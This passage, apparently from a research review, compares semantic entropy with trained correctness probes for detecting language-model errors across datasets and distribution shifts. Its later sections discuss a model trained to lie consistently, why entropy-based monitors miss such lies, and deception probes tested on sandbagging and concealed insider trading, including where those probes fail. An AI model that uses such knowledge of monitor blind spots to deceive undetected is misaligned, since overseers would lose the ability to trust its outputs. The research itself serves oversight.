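| The same, plus a second model's probe | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy can score below 0.5 on self-consistent errors because these wrong answers have almost no entropy, while some of the right ones have more. The correctness probes also did worse on these errors, but they stayed well above chance, even on a dataset they had not trained on. No entropy probe could have done much to detect them, so the result is fairly strong evidence for external labels. The test somewhat favours the correctness probes, since all the wrong answers in their training data were self-consistent errors. An ordinary training set would also include easier errors, so the probe would be fitted less closely to the self-consistent ones.

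The last row adds a probe on another model's hidden states as it processes the same answer. This helps because different models often don't make the same confident errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. However, the second model has to process every answer, which loses some of the efficiency that makes internal monitors attractive.

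### Entropy and correctness on the same questions

Both kinds of error occur in deployment, so a monitor's overall performance depends on the proportion of each. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* compared sampled semantic entropy with a correctness probe on four models. The table gives each method's AUROC for detecting errors on TriviaQA and the rank correlation between the two methods' scores.

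| Model | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy | Lead of semantic entropy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.073 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.071 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.888 | 0.844 | −0.044 | 0.54 |

Semantic entropy did better on two models, the correctness probe did better on one, and they tied on the fourth. The comparison is slightly unfair to the correctness probe, which used only the question, while semantic entropy required several sampled answers. A semantic entropy probe would normally do worse than the sampled entropy it approximates. The researchers also trained and tested on the same datasets, so the results don't show which signal works better when the data changes.

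With Qwen, many questions had almost zero entropy, including some it answered wrong. The correctness probe gave these questions a range of scores and often rated the wrong answers as riskier. The two signals were only moderately correlated, so the researchers combined them in a two-input logistic regression. On average across the four models, this improved error detection on all three datasets, whether they measured uncertainty by semantic entropy, a semantic entropy probe or the probability of the answer.

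AUROC can hide how much confident errors matter in practice. The researchers therefore also chose a target error rate, set the threshold for answering on one set of questions to meet it, and checked the error rate among answered questions on another. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, the uncertainty measures alone could not bring the error rate below 15% unless nearly every answer was withheld. With strict targets, the actual error rate was well above the target. Adding the correctness probe lowered the minimum achievable error rate and brought the actual rates closer to the targets.

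The yes/no questions in BioASQ may have contributed to the floor. A model that always answers "yes" has zero entropy on those questions and is wrong whenever the answer is "no".

On MedicalQA, the hardest of the three datasets, adding the correctness probe to sampled semantic entropy did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. The gains on the other datasets are slightly overstated because the researchers fitted the combination on the same examples they had used to train the correctness probe. Still, a developer who has correctness labels for the intended kind of question seems to have little reason to use uncertainty alone.

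### Errors that come from strong associations

Tan and colleagues sorted errors by the model's behaviour, while *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by how the model produced them. In its example, a model wrongly gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago. His name and the city often occur together in the training text, and the same association helps the model answer correctly that he studied there. When a model has learned nothing about a person, it may still name a city, but that answer depends little on the person's name.

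To tell these cases apart, they asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata, and did the following for each question:

1. Record the model's probabilities for the next token after a prompt such as "The name of the father of [person] is".
2. Run the prompt again while blocking attention to the tokens of the person's name, so that later tokens can't draw information from them.
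3. Measure how much the probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
4. If the answer was wrong, call it "associated" when the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues tested several detectors on each type of error, and the table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

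| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The researchers trained all three probes on external labels, using the same type of error as in the test. The probes still did poorly on associated errors, so external labels did not solve the problem. Mistral's results were similar. When the researchers mixed the two types of error in training, detection of unassociated errors also fell, from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

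Fine-tuning, a more flexible method, had the same difficulty, so the weak results are not only a limitation of small probes. Llama was fine-tuned to refuse questions it had got wrong and still answer those it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new unassociated errors, but after training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new associated errors.

The sorting method probably sharpens the contrast. Associated errors are those that depend on the name even more than the average right answer does, so they resemble right answers partly by definition. Blocking attention may also change a concentrated distribution more than a spread-out one, in which case step 4 tends to select confident errors. However, the researchers point out that corrupting the hidden states at the name and at the last token, a test that played no part in the sorting, also affected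 associated errors and right answers similarly.

The high scores on unassociated errors also call for caution, because page views alone reached 0.87. A probe could therefore achieve most of its score by recognising obscure names, without detecting the model's uncertainty.

Tan and colleagues' correctness probes did better on confident errors, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on familiar data. One likely reason is that their probes read the answer as well as the question, whereas Cheang and colleagues took their signals from the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues also found much more information about confidence after the answer than before it. A developer worried about confident errors should therefore probably place the probe after the answer, even though the system will then generate some answers it withholds.

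Premise 4 can also fail when the questions change, as in Cheang and colleagues' data. Among the least-viewed people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, compared with 34% and 14% among the most-viewed. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors on obscure people and 29% on famous ones. If a developer validates an uncertainty monitor on obscure people and users mostly ask about famous ones, the monitor will miss a much larger share of errors than it did in validation.

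### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is an extreme case because its questions target false beliefs that models pick up from human writing. *The Confidence Manifold* reported an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes. It also reported that probes trained to predict semantic entropy failed to separate right from wrong answers, as one would expect given how poorly semantic entropy itself separates them.

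The gap between the two scores overstates the advantage a correctness probe would have in use. The researchers supplied the right and wrong answers, and the probes read the model's hidden states for those answers. Semantic entropy came from the model's own samples, so it has the same value for every supplied answer to a question. It would score exactly 0.5 if the test paired one supplied right answer with one supplied wrong answer for every question. A misconception may also be easier to detect in a supplied answer than in one the model has just chosen.

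The advantage was also specific to misconceptions. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA but 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary datasets, about the same as a simple classifier trained on correctness labels, which scored 0.91 to 0.97. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred badly, averaging 0.39 to 0.66 on those three datasets, depending on the model. A probe trained on external labels can therefore catch confident errors that resemble its training examples, but that doesn't make it a general detector of confident errors.

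### Labels that combine confidence with the right answer

Computer vision researchers faced the same problem before large language models. An image classifier assigns a probability to each class and chooses the class with the highest. Researchers usually took that highest probability as the classifier's confidence, but it can be close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) instead trained a network to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.

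If the true class has a probability above 1/2, no other class can be as probable, so the classifier is right. If the true class has a probability below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must be more probable, because the average is 1/K, so the classifier is wrong. Between 1/K and 1/2, the classifier may be right or wrong. An answer with 95% on the wrong class is very confident by the usual measure, but its true-class probability is at most 5%.

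The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so Corbière and colleagues computed the target from labelled training images and trained the second network to estimate it from the classifier's features. Its estimates predicted failures better than the highest probability and two other measures on every dataset they tried. The target also gives the network more information than a correct/incorrect label does, because an error with 45% on the true class gets a different target from an error with 1%.

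For language models, the counterpart of the correct class's probability is the share of sampled answers that are correct. If the classes are groups of answers with the same meaning, the probability of the correct group equals the chance that a random sample is right. Kadavath and colleagues used this share as a label in 2022. It marks confident errors clearly because it is zero for any question the model always gets wrong.

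They added an output for the prediction to a 52-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it, first on trivia alone and then on four tasks. The AUROC below measures how well the prediction separated questions the model usually got right from the others. A lower Brier score is better.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
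|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (completing a passage) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia, the model made well-calibrated predictions on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated ones elsewhere. On arithmetic, its predictions were excellent at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, but the probabilities were too low, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have withheld many correct answers. On LAMBADA, the model gave almost every answer a low probability, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5.

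Training on four tasks helped even on GSM8K, which was not one of them, although the predictions there went from mostly too low to too high. The share-correct label lets the probe detect confident errors on familiar questions, but the link to correctness that the probe learns may not hold on new ones.

### Deliberate falsehoods

When a model makes a confident error, it usually has no better answer available. But Tan and colleagues' definition is based only on behaviour, so it would also cover a model that has the right answer and consistently gives a false one.

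Semantic entropy measures how much the model's output varies, not whether the output matches the information in its hidden states. A model like Jayabahu's, which learned to report a secret bit truthfully to allies and to give every rival the opposite, answers both groups with complete consistency. Its semantic entropy is therefore zero for both, and a monitor that predicted entropy perfectly would score 0.5 at detecting the lies. Entropy would peak at 0.69 nats if the model lied to rivals in half of its attempts, and would fall as it lied more often than that.

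Some lies might still raise the entropy, because a model that invents a cover story could give different details each time. An entropy monitor might flag these inconsistencies, but it would miss a model that told the same story every time.

Asking the model to judge its own answer could work better, because a model that has the right answer could reject a false one it gave. This works only if the model replies honestly, and a model with a reason to lie in its answer may have the same reason to endorse the lie when asked about it.

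## When external labels transfer well

Most of the correctness probes that transferred badly in earlier tests were trained on a few thousand short answers. Developers can now collect external labels on longer and more varied text, because a language model with a search engine can check facts that aren't in an answer key. Probes trained on such labels have beaten sampled semantic entropy by wide margins, even on some unfamiliar data. Broader tests show that this success depends on how the new data differs from the training data, and that a score that requires no training is often better on short answers.

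### Labels from a model with web search

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented details in answers several paragraphs long. They labelled entities such as names, dates and citations, because each is a definite run of tokens that a monitor can flag as the model writes it. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, identified the entities in each answer and marked each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated. The training set had about 25,000 answers from five models, on subjects including law, medicine, biography and landmark court cases.

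The linear probe gives every token a probability, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. An error may affect only some of an entity's tokens, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so training gradually moves from penalising every token in an entity to penalising only the highest-scoring one.

To check the labels, the researchers had a person independently search the web for a sample of 50 entities. That person agreed with 84% of the labels, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be about ten points higher or lower. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling model caught 729 of these (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

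The labelling model missed 175 planted errors because it failed to pick them out as entities. It correctly flagged every planted error that it did pick out. The main tests score only the entities that the labelling model picked out, so overlooked errors don't lower a probe's AUROC, although a user would still see them.

False flags lower a probe's measured score. Suppose 30 of every 100 entities are wrong and the labelling model flags them all, along with 11 of the 70 correct ones. A probe that detected real errors perfectly would score only about 0.87 against these labels. With half the entities wrong and the same false-flag rate, it would score about 0.93. A probe that scores above the limit for its dataset must have partly learned the labelling model's mistakes. One mistake that is easy to learn is labelling true but obscure facts as hallucinated when they can't be verified online.

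### Results on long answers and mathematics

The table compares the AUROC of the linear probe with that of two untrained measures. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. The training data included LongFact (long factual answers) and TriviaQA, but not HealthBench (medical conversations) or MATH.

| Model | Test data | Linear probe | Sampled semantic entropy | Token entropy |
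|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | LongFact | 0.867 | 0.714 | 0.712 |
| | HealthBench | 0.873 | 0.604 | 0.647 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.810 | 0.842 |
| | MATH | 0.864 | 0.793 | 0.689 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LongFact | 0.854 | 0.719 | 0.742 |
| | HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.654 | 0.665 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.938 |
| | MATH | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.782 |

The probe did as well on medical conversations as on LongFact. The mathematics result is more surprising, because the training labels were mostly about facts about the world, and a wrong solution may contain no invented entity. But with the smaller model, semantic entropy did slightly better than the probe on mathematics, and token entropy did better than the probe on trivia.

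Semantic entropy is probably at a disadvantage on long answers. To score an entity, Obeso and colleagues gave the model the text before it, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings varied. After "She is best known for", the model might name different real achievements in different continuations, so the entropy would be high even if every continuation were true. The probe also reads the entity itself, while this version of semantic entropy depends only on the preceding text.

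More importantly, the baselines did not include a probe trained to predict semantic entropy. The experiment shows that a probe trained on 25,000 labelled answers can beat an untrained measure of uncertainty, but it doesn't show that training the same probe on an internal label would make it worse. The semantic entropy probes in the 2024 experiment did worse than sampled semantic entropy, so an entropy probe might also fall well short of 0.87 here, but that is only a guess.

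The researchers also asked the model, without training it for the task, whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination. This gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the model on external labels for this question made little difference.

Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. On TriviaQA's short answers, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained on short ones scored about 0.10 below those trained on long ones, no matter how many short examples they were trained on. A developer therefore can't replace long-form labels with more trivia questions.

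A monitor with a high AUROC can still be of limited use. On LongFact, the linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 65% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of supported ones. The researchers also tested a stronger probe that uses LoRA adapters, which are small trained additions to the model's weights. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, they stopped an answer whenever this probe's score passed 0.5. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 28% to 50%, but it answered only 19% of the questions, down from 76%. These figures imply that the monitor withheld more than half of the correct answers the model would otherwise have given.

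### Transfer between models

A probe trained on one model could also check text written by another. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes on five models and passed each model's answers through the other four. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe checked its own model's text. For Mistral-Small-24B, training the probe on answers from Llama-3.1-8B worked nearly as well as training it on Mistral's own answers.

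Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, found something similar with labels for whole claims. Four of the six authors of the 2024 entropy-probe study also worked on this one, which used external labels. Their method works as follows:

1. A model writes a long answer.
2. A second model splits it into short claims that make sense on their own.
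3. A system that retrieves documents marks each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. A model reads each claim by itself, and the probe learns to predict the mark from the hidden state at the last token.

The probes were trained on LongFact and tested on biographies. Their scores ranged only from 0.73 for a model with 3 billion parameters to 0.76 for one with 405 billion. The probes beat semantic entropy and P(True), and roughly matched the best sampling methods with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

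A probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.77 on claims written by the 405-billion-parameter one, slightly better than the larger model's own probe. The smaller model's probe had no access to the larger model's hidden states, so it can't have been measuring how uncertain the larger model was as it wrote. On claims from GPT-4o-mini, a model from a different company, the scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.71.

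These results are evidence against the probes detecting a purely internal signal. Most of what they detect is what Ashuach and colleagues call public, meaning that another capable model can extract it from the same text. External labels suit such a signal because they describe the text and don't depend on which model reads it. Semantic entropy describes one model's answers, and another model may be certain where the first was not.

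But transfer between models doesn't prove that the probes detect truth. Different models tend to lack the same obscure facts, so a probe that detected obscurity would also transfer. Labels that count unverifiable details as hallucinated would favour such a probe.

Han and colleagues also describe their probes as well calibrated, but their evidence is that accuracy on the remaining claims rises as they discard the lowest-scoring ones. This shows that the probes rank claims well, but it doesn't show that their probabilities are accurate.

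### When the label changes meaning

A probe may also fail on new data because "true" or "honest" means something different in that data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. With Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The probes also worked on some earlier tests of deliberate deception.

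They failed on two new datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the first, which concerns sycophancy, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted the second answer as a lie if the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the expert. In the other dataset, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as a lie.

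Both failures are partly due to how the label is defined. The sycophancy label compares the model's answer with its own earlier answer, not with the correct one, so it is an internal label as defined here. The second dataset reverses the usual link between truth and honesty. A probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, as we would expect if it had learned to mark true statements as lies. These failures are less of a concern for a developer who only wants to catch factual errors than for one who wants to catch lies.

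Post-training changed how well the probes transferred. Probes trained on the factual statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that worked before post-training may therefore need retesting afterwards, even if its labels are still correct.

A single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. The information was therefore available in a common form that training on one kind of statement had not found. However, the researchers cross-validated this probe on held-out examples from the same datasets, so the result shows that broad training can cover several known meanings of honesty, but not that it makes a probe work for a new one.

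The study also offers a better way to compare two probes' weight vectors, w₁ and w₂. Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A version that takes account of the test data explained 98%:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, and the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. This correlation unsurprisingly predicts transfer so well because w₂ comes from a probe trained on the test domain, where it is almost always right, so any probe that gives similar scores must also do well. The measure can't be used to forecast transfer to a domain without labels. But it shows that two probes can have very different weights and still give similar scores, so large angles between them are weak evidence for separate kinds of truth.

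### Five degrees of shift

Stacey and colleagues give the broadest test of external labels. They kept the number of training examples at 1,800 and made the training data progressively less like the test data. To test on TriviaQA, for example, they trained probes on:

- TriviaQA itself;
- nine other datasets, with 200 examples from each;
- one other question-answering dataset, on medicine;
- three summarisation datasets, with 600 examples from each;
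- one dataset of summarised conversations.

The table gives scores for the method that transferred best overall, a small neural network whose input is the middle layer's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens. The scores are again prediction-rejection ratios, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 a random one. The last row is the untrained baseline, whole-answer probability.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, short answers | Gemma-2-9B, short answers | Llama-3.1-8B, long answers | Gemma-2-9B, long answers |
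|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None (whole-answer probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

The researchers compared 11 trained methods on short answers, across two models and four kinds of unfamiliar data. Only one of the 88 scores, from a hybrid method, beat whole-answer probability, and only by 0.02. That lead is too small to mean much, since another probe's score varied by about 0.03 between random seeds in a similar test.

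The order of the rows also shows that it is hard to predict which shift is larger. Probes trained on three summarisation datasets did better on short questions than probes trained on medical questions. The medical dataset shares the task but covers a narrow subject, so varied training data may matter more than training on the same task.

Collecting more examples of the same kind helped little. For Llama, four times as many examples raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.40 with nine training datasets, and from 0.30 to 0.32 with a different task. More complicated probes did not help much either. How a linear probe was fitted mattered more. On a different task, probes fitted by gradient descent scored 0.26, while those fitted by solving for the weights directly scored 0.05, or 0.11 with a penalty on large weights.

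Stacey and colleagues also retested the LoRA probes that Obeso and colleagues had released. The probes scored 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones, even though their training set was larger and more carefully labelled. The two studies tested different things, so their results need not conflict. Obeso and colleagues changed the subject of the text but usually kept its long, fact-heavy style and the same labelling method. Stacey and colleagues treated each answer as one entity. The probes had learned to detect conflicts with facts about the world, but two of the three long-answer datasets in the retest were news summaries, in which a mistake is usually a conflict with the article.

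### Separating the training label from the grader

The near-zero scores on long answers depend partly on which model grades the answers. Stacey and colleagues mainly used AlignScore, the small consistency checker, but also graded the answers with GPT-5. They varied the training labels and the test grades separately, so we can tell whether a higher probe score comes from better training labels or only from a different grader at test time.

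The table shows all four combinations for Llama-3.1-8B. The short-answer scores average two datasets, while the long-answer scores come only from PubMedQA, which contains questions about medical research.

| Labels used in training | Grades used in the test | Short, same dataset | Short, nine others | Short, different task | Long, same dataset | Long, nine others | Long, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
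| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

On short answers from a different task, changing the training labels raised the score by only 0.01 or 0.04, depending on the grader, while changing the grader raised it by 0.16 or 0.19. Most of the apparent improvement in robustness therefore came from changing the grader. The training labels mattered more with nine training datasets, where using GPT-5's labels raised the score by 0.04 when AlignScore graded the answers and by 0.11 when GPT-5 did.

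The effects on long answers were larger and less consistent. With GPT-5 as the grader, changing the training labels raised the score from 0.06 to 0.46 on a different task but made almost no difference with nine datasets (0.32 versus 0.31). Probes trained on GPT-5's labels fell to about chance or below when AlignScore graded the same kind of answers, so the two graders were evidently measuring different things.

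One likely reason is that AlignScore gives low scores to PubMedQA answers that say only "yes" or "no". A probe can predict these scores by detecting whether an answer includes an explanation, a shortcut created by the grader. This shortcut isn't the whole problem, because good and bad answers remained hard to separate among the longer answers.

A small human check supports GPT-5's grades on some datasets. One researcher compared pairs of answers, and the team measured how well each grader agreed with those judgments, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.94 on TriviaQA and 0.52 on news summaries, compared with 0.84 and 0.32 for AlignScore. AlignScore did slightly better on science questions. With only 50 pairs per dataset, these differences are uncertain, but both graders were clearly less reliable on summaries. A developer who wants external labels for long answers may therefore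 have to improve the grader before the probe.

The comparison with whole-answer probability used AlignScore and two measures of overlap with the reference answer, not GPT-5's grades. A probe trained on GPT-5's labels might beat whole-answer probability when GPT-5's grades are the measure. By exact match with the reference answer, the probe trained on nine other datasets scored 0.48 and whole-answer probability scored 0.69.

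### Scores that need no labels

Whole-answer probability has a weakness on long text. It multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so if each token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.12 and a 40-token answer has 0.015. When answers vary in length, the score partly measures length. A long answer can also be worded in many ways, so a low probability may only mean that another wording was equally good.

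Stacey and colleagues built a hybrid that uses the probe on familiar inputs and the probability on unfamiliar ones. It measures how far an input's hidden state lies from the training data, then ranks that distance against those of the training examples. At rank R, from 0 for the nearest to 1 for the farthest, the weights are:

- for R up to 0.5, a weight of R + 0.5 on the probability and the rest on the probe;
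- for R above 0.5, a weight of 1 on the probability and none on the probe.

An input closer than 80% of the training examples (R = 0.2) therefore gets 70% of its score from the probability. On short answers, the hybrid scored 0.66 for Llama and 0.67 for Gemma on familiar data, better than either the probe or the probability alone. On the three largest shifts, it matched whole-answer probability exactly, so its robustness came from not using the probe. With nine training datasets, it scored 0.61 for both models, beating the probability for Llama but not for Gemma. It did not work on long answers, where the probability is not a useful fallback.

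Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, propose a different untrained score, based on attention. A language model has many attention heads, each of which spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens when it processes a new one. If the weights are p₁, p₂ and so on, the score for one head at one token is

1 − Σ pᵢ²

One minus the sum of a head's squared attention weights is 0 when the head puts all its weight on one token, and 0.75 when it divides the weight equally among four. It also equals the trace of the softmax Jacobian, which measures how easily a small change could alter the head's attention. One proposed explanation is that training makes attention more focused for facts the model has learned well, so widely spread attention should be a sign of error. As a small model trained, its attention did become slightly more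 focused for questions it was learning to answer.

The score, averaged over all heads, reached an AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets without any training. Logistic regression on the separate heads raised this by 0.141 on datasets it was trained on. On other datasets, the trained probe and the plain average differed by only 0.001, even though each training dataset had up to 30,000 examples. The probe had learned from external labels which heads mattered on one dataset, but this did not measurably help on another.

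A probe trained on hidden states did no better after transfer, with an AUROC of 0.739. It used the last layer, which Stacey and colleagues found to be less robust than the middle ones, so a probe on a middle layer might have beaten the average. Ostmeier and colleagues give conflicting figures for how much the probe's AUROC dropped. Its averages were 0.868 on familiar data and 0.739 on unfamiliar data, a drop of 0.13, but another passage gives the drop as 0.299.

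The untrained average scored from 0.63 on checking factual claims to 0.88 on mathematics, and token entropy did better with Llama-3.1-8B. Attention can spread more widely in a longer text, so some of the success on mathematics may come from hard problems having longer solutions. The comparison also left out whole-answer probability, the strongest simple baseline for short answers.

### Program code in a new language or benchmark

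Code provides a cleaner external label than most text because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then judge whether each was correct. They trained one set of linear probes to predict whether the program passed its tests, and another to predict whether the model's judgment was right.

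The table compares the probes with the model's own confidence, taken from the probability of its "yes" or "no". Results for a new language are averaged over the six ways to train on one of Python, C++ and Java and test on another. Results for a new benchmark are averaged over training on a set of algorithmic puzzles and testing on a set of practical programming tasks, and the reverse.

| What the score predicts | Model | Probe, same language | Probe, new language | Confidence, new language | Probe, new benchmark | Confidence, new benchmark |
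|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | Qwen3-Coder | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.677 | 0.733 |
| Program is correct | gpt-oss | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.691 | 0.633 | 0.685 |
| Verdict is right | Qwen3-Coder | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.643 | 0.498 | 0.611 |
| Verdict is right | gpt-oss | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.536 | 0.477 | 0.571 |

On a new language, the probes lost 0.09 to 0.17 AUROC, while confidence lost at most 0.005. The probes still did at least as well as confidence because they had started much higher. A developer who compared only these losses would choose the wrong monitor for gpt-oss's verdicts. On a new benchmark, confidence was better on average in every row, and the verdict probes did no better than guessing.

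The probes also did not use all the information in the external label. Test results distinguish a good program from a bad one for the same problem, which a measure such as semantic entropy cannot do. But when Campos and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem in a new language, all the methods scored only 0.58 to 0.64. The methods predicted correctness mostly by recognising problems that the model tends to fail.

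One of the more robust methods used the model's own verdict as its training label. The researchers first looked for a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, meaning that copying it from one program to another also transfers the "yes" or "no". They then trained a probe to predict the verdict from those six dimensions and treated a prediction close to 50% as a warning that the verdict might be wrong. In a new language, this probe scored 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder, while the ordinary correctness probe scored 0.668.

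This gives some support to internal labels, with two reservations. The method trained only on programs that the model had judged correctly, so choosing them still required test results. It also changed the probe's input along with its label, and the input clearly mattered, since random six-dimensional parts scored only 0.48 to 0.61. For gpt-oss, the same method scored 0.646, slightly below the ordinary probe.

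### Coverage, label quality and the choice of label

These studies suggest that correctness probes transferred poorly mainly because their training data was too narrow and their labels too poor, and less because the labels were external. Several comparisons support the point about narrow data. Probes trained on long answers learned something that probes trained on short answers did not, no matter how many short answers were used. On short answers, training on nine datasets gave better results than training on one, with the same number of examples. Probes trained jointly on several kinds of honesty also worked on kinds where probes trained on a single kind failed.

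Coverage alone can't explain why the semantic entropy probe beat the correctness probe in 2024, because both trained on the same questions from a single dataset. It could explain the difference only if correctness probes need more varied data than entropy probes do. None of these studies tested this by training both kinds of probe on narrow and broad data.

Label quality is a more direct rival explanation, because the word-overlap grading used in 2024 added errors to the correctness labels but not to the entropy labels. In Stacey and colleagues' tests, more accurate grading improved correctness probes, but the improvement was much smaller on a different task than with a broad mixture of datasets. Balanced labels also improved transfer in most tests.

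Neither remedy has been enough on short answers. Even correctness probes trained on nine datasets did worse than whole-answer probability when AlignScore graded the answers. The evidence for external labels is better on long factual answers, where the untrained scores are weak and Obeso and colleagues' probes still outperformed them in a new subject. The evidence is much weaker on summaries, where probes trained on other datasets performed close to chance.

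Cost is a smaller objection to external labels than it was in 2024. Han and colleagues paid about $6.60 to check 1,000 claims, roughly two thirds of it for searches. At that price, a developer could label 25,000 claims for $165. But a search engine can confirm only what somebody has published. For questions about a company's private documents, or facts that few web pages mention, the developer would still need another source of labels, whereas semantic entropy can be computed without external labels.

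## Rules for choosing and checking a monitor's label

Developers can use semantic entropy as a label for factual error without an answer key, but most other monitors have no equivalent. Sampling ten replies to a request doesn't reveal whether the user is planning a cyberattack, and a model can repeat the same lie in every sample. Developers of these monitors therefore train on substitutes, such as an instruction in the prompt or a label assigned by another model. Their results can help developers choose a label for any monitor.

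### Labels for deception

Researchers often define a lie as a false statement by a speaker who believes it to be false, but they can't observe a model's beliefs directly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used the model's instructions as labels instead. They told the model, in the system prompt, to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and followed both prompts with the same statement. They ignored the statement's last five tokens so that the probe couldn't detect whether it turned out to be true. The probe learned to predict the instruction, as a stand-in for an intention to deceive.

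The original probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, the average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689, with scores from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the hidden states contained information that distinguished honest from deceptive replies.

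The lowest score came from a dataset that puts the model under pressure to lie, often as part of a role. In one example, the model played a spokesperson for an aircraft manufacturer, and the probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. The probe may have been detecting a departure from the role, much as the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested often responded to compliance. The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of training statements. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the lowest score from 0.374 to 0.697, although the researchers picked those instructions after seeing the results.

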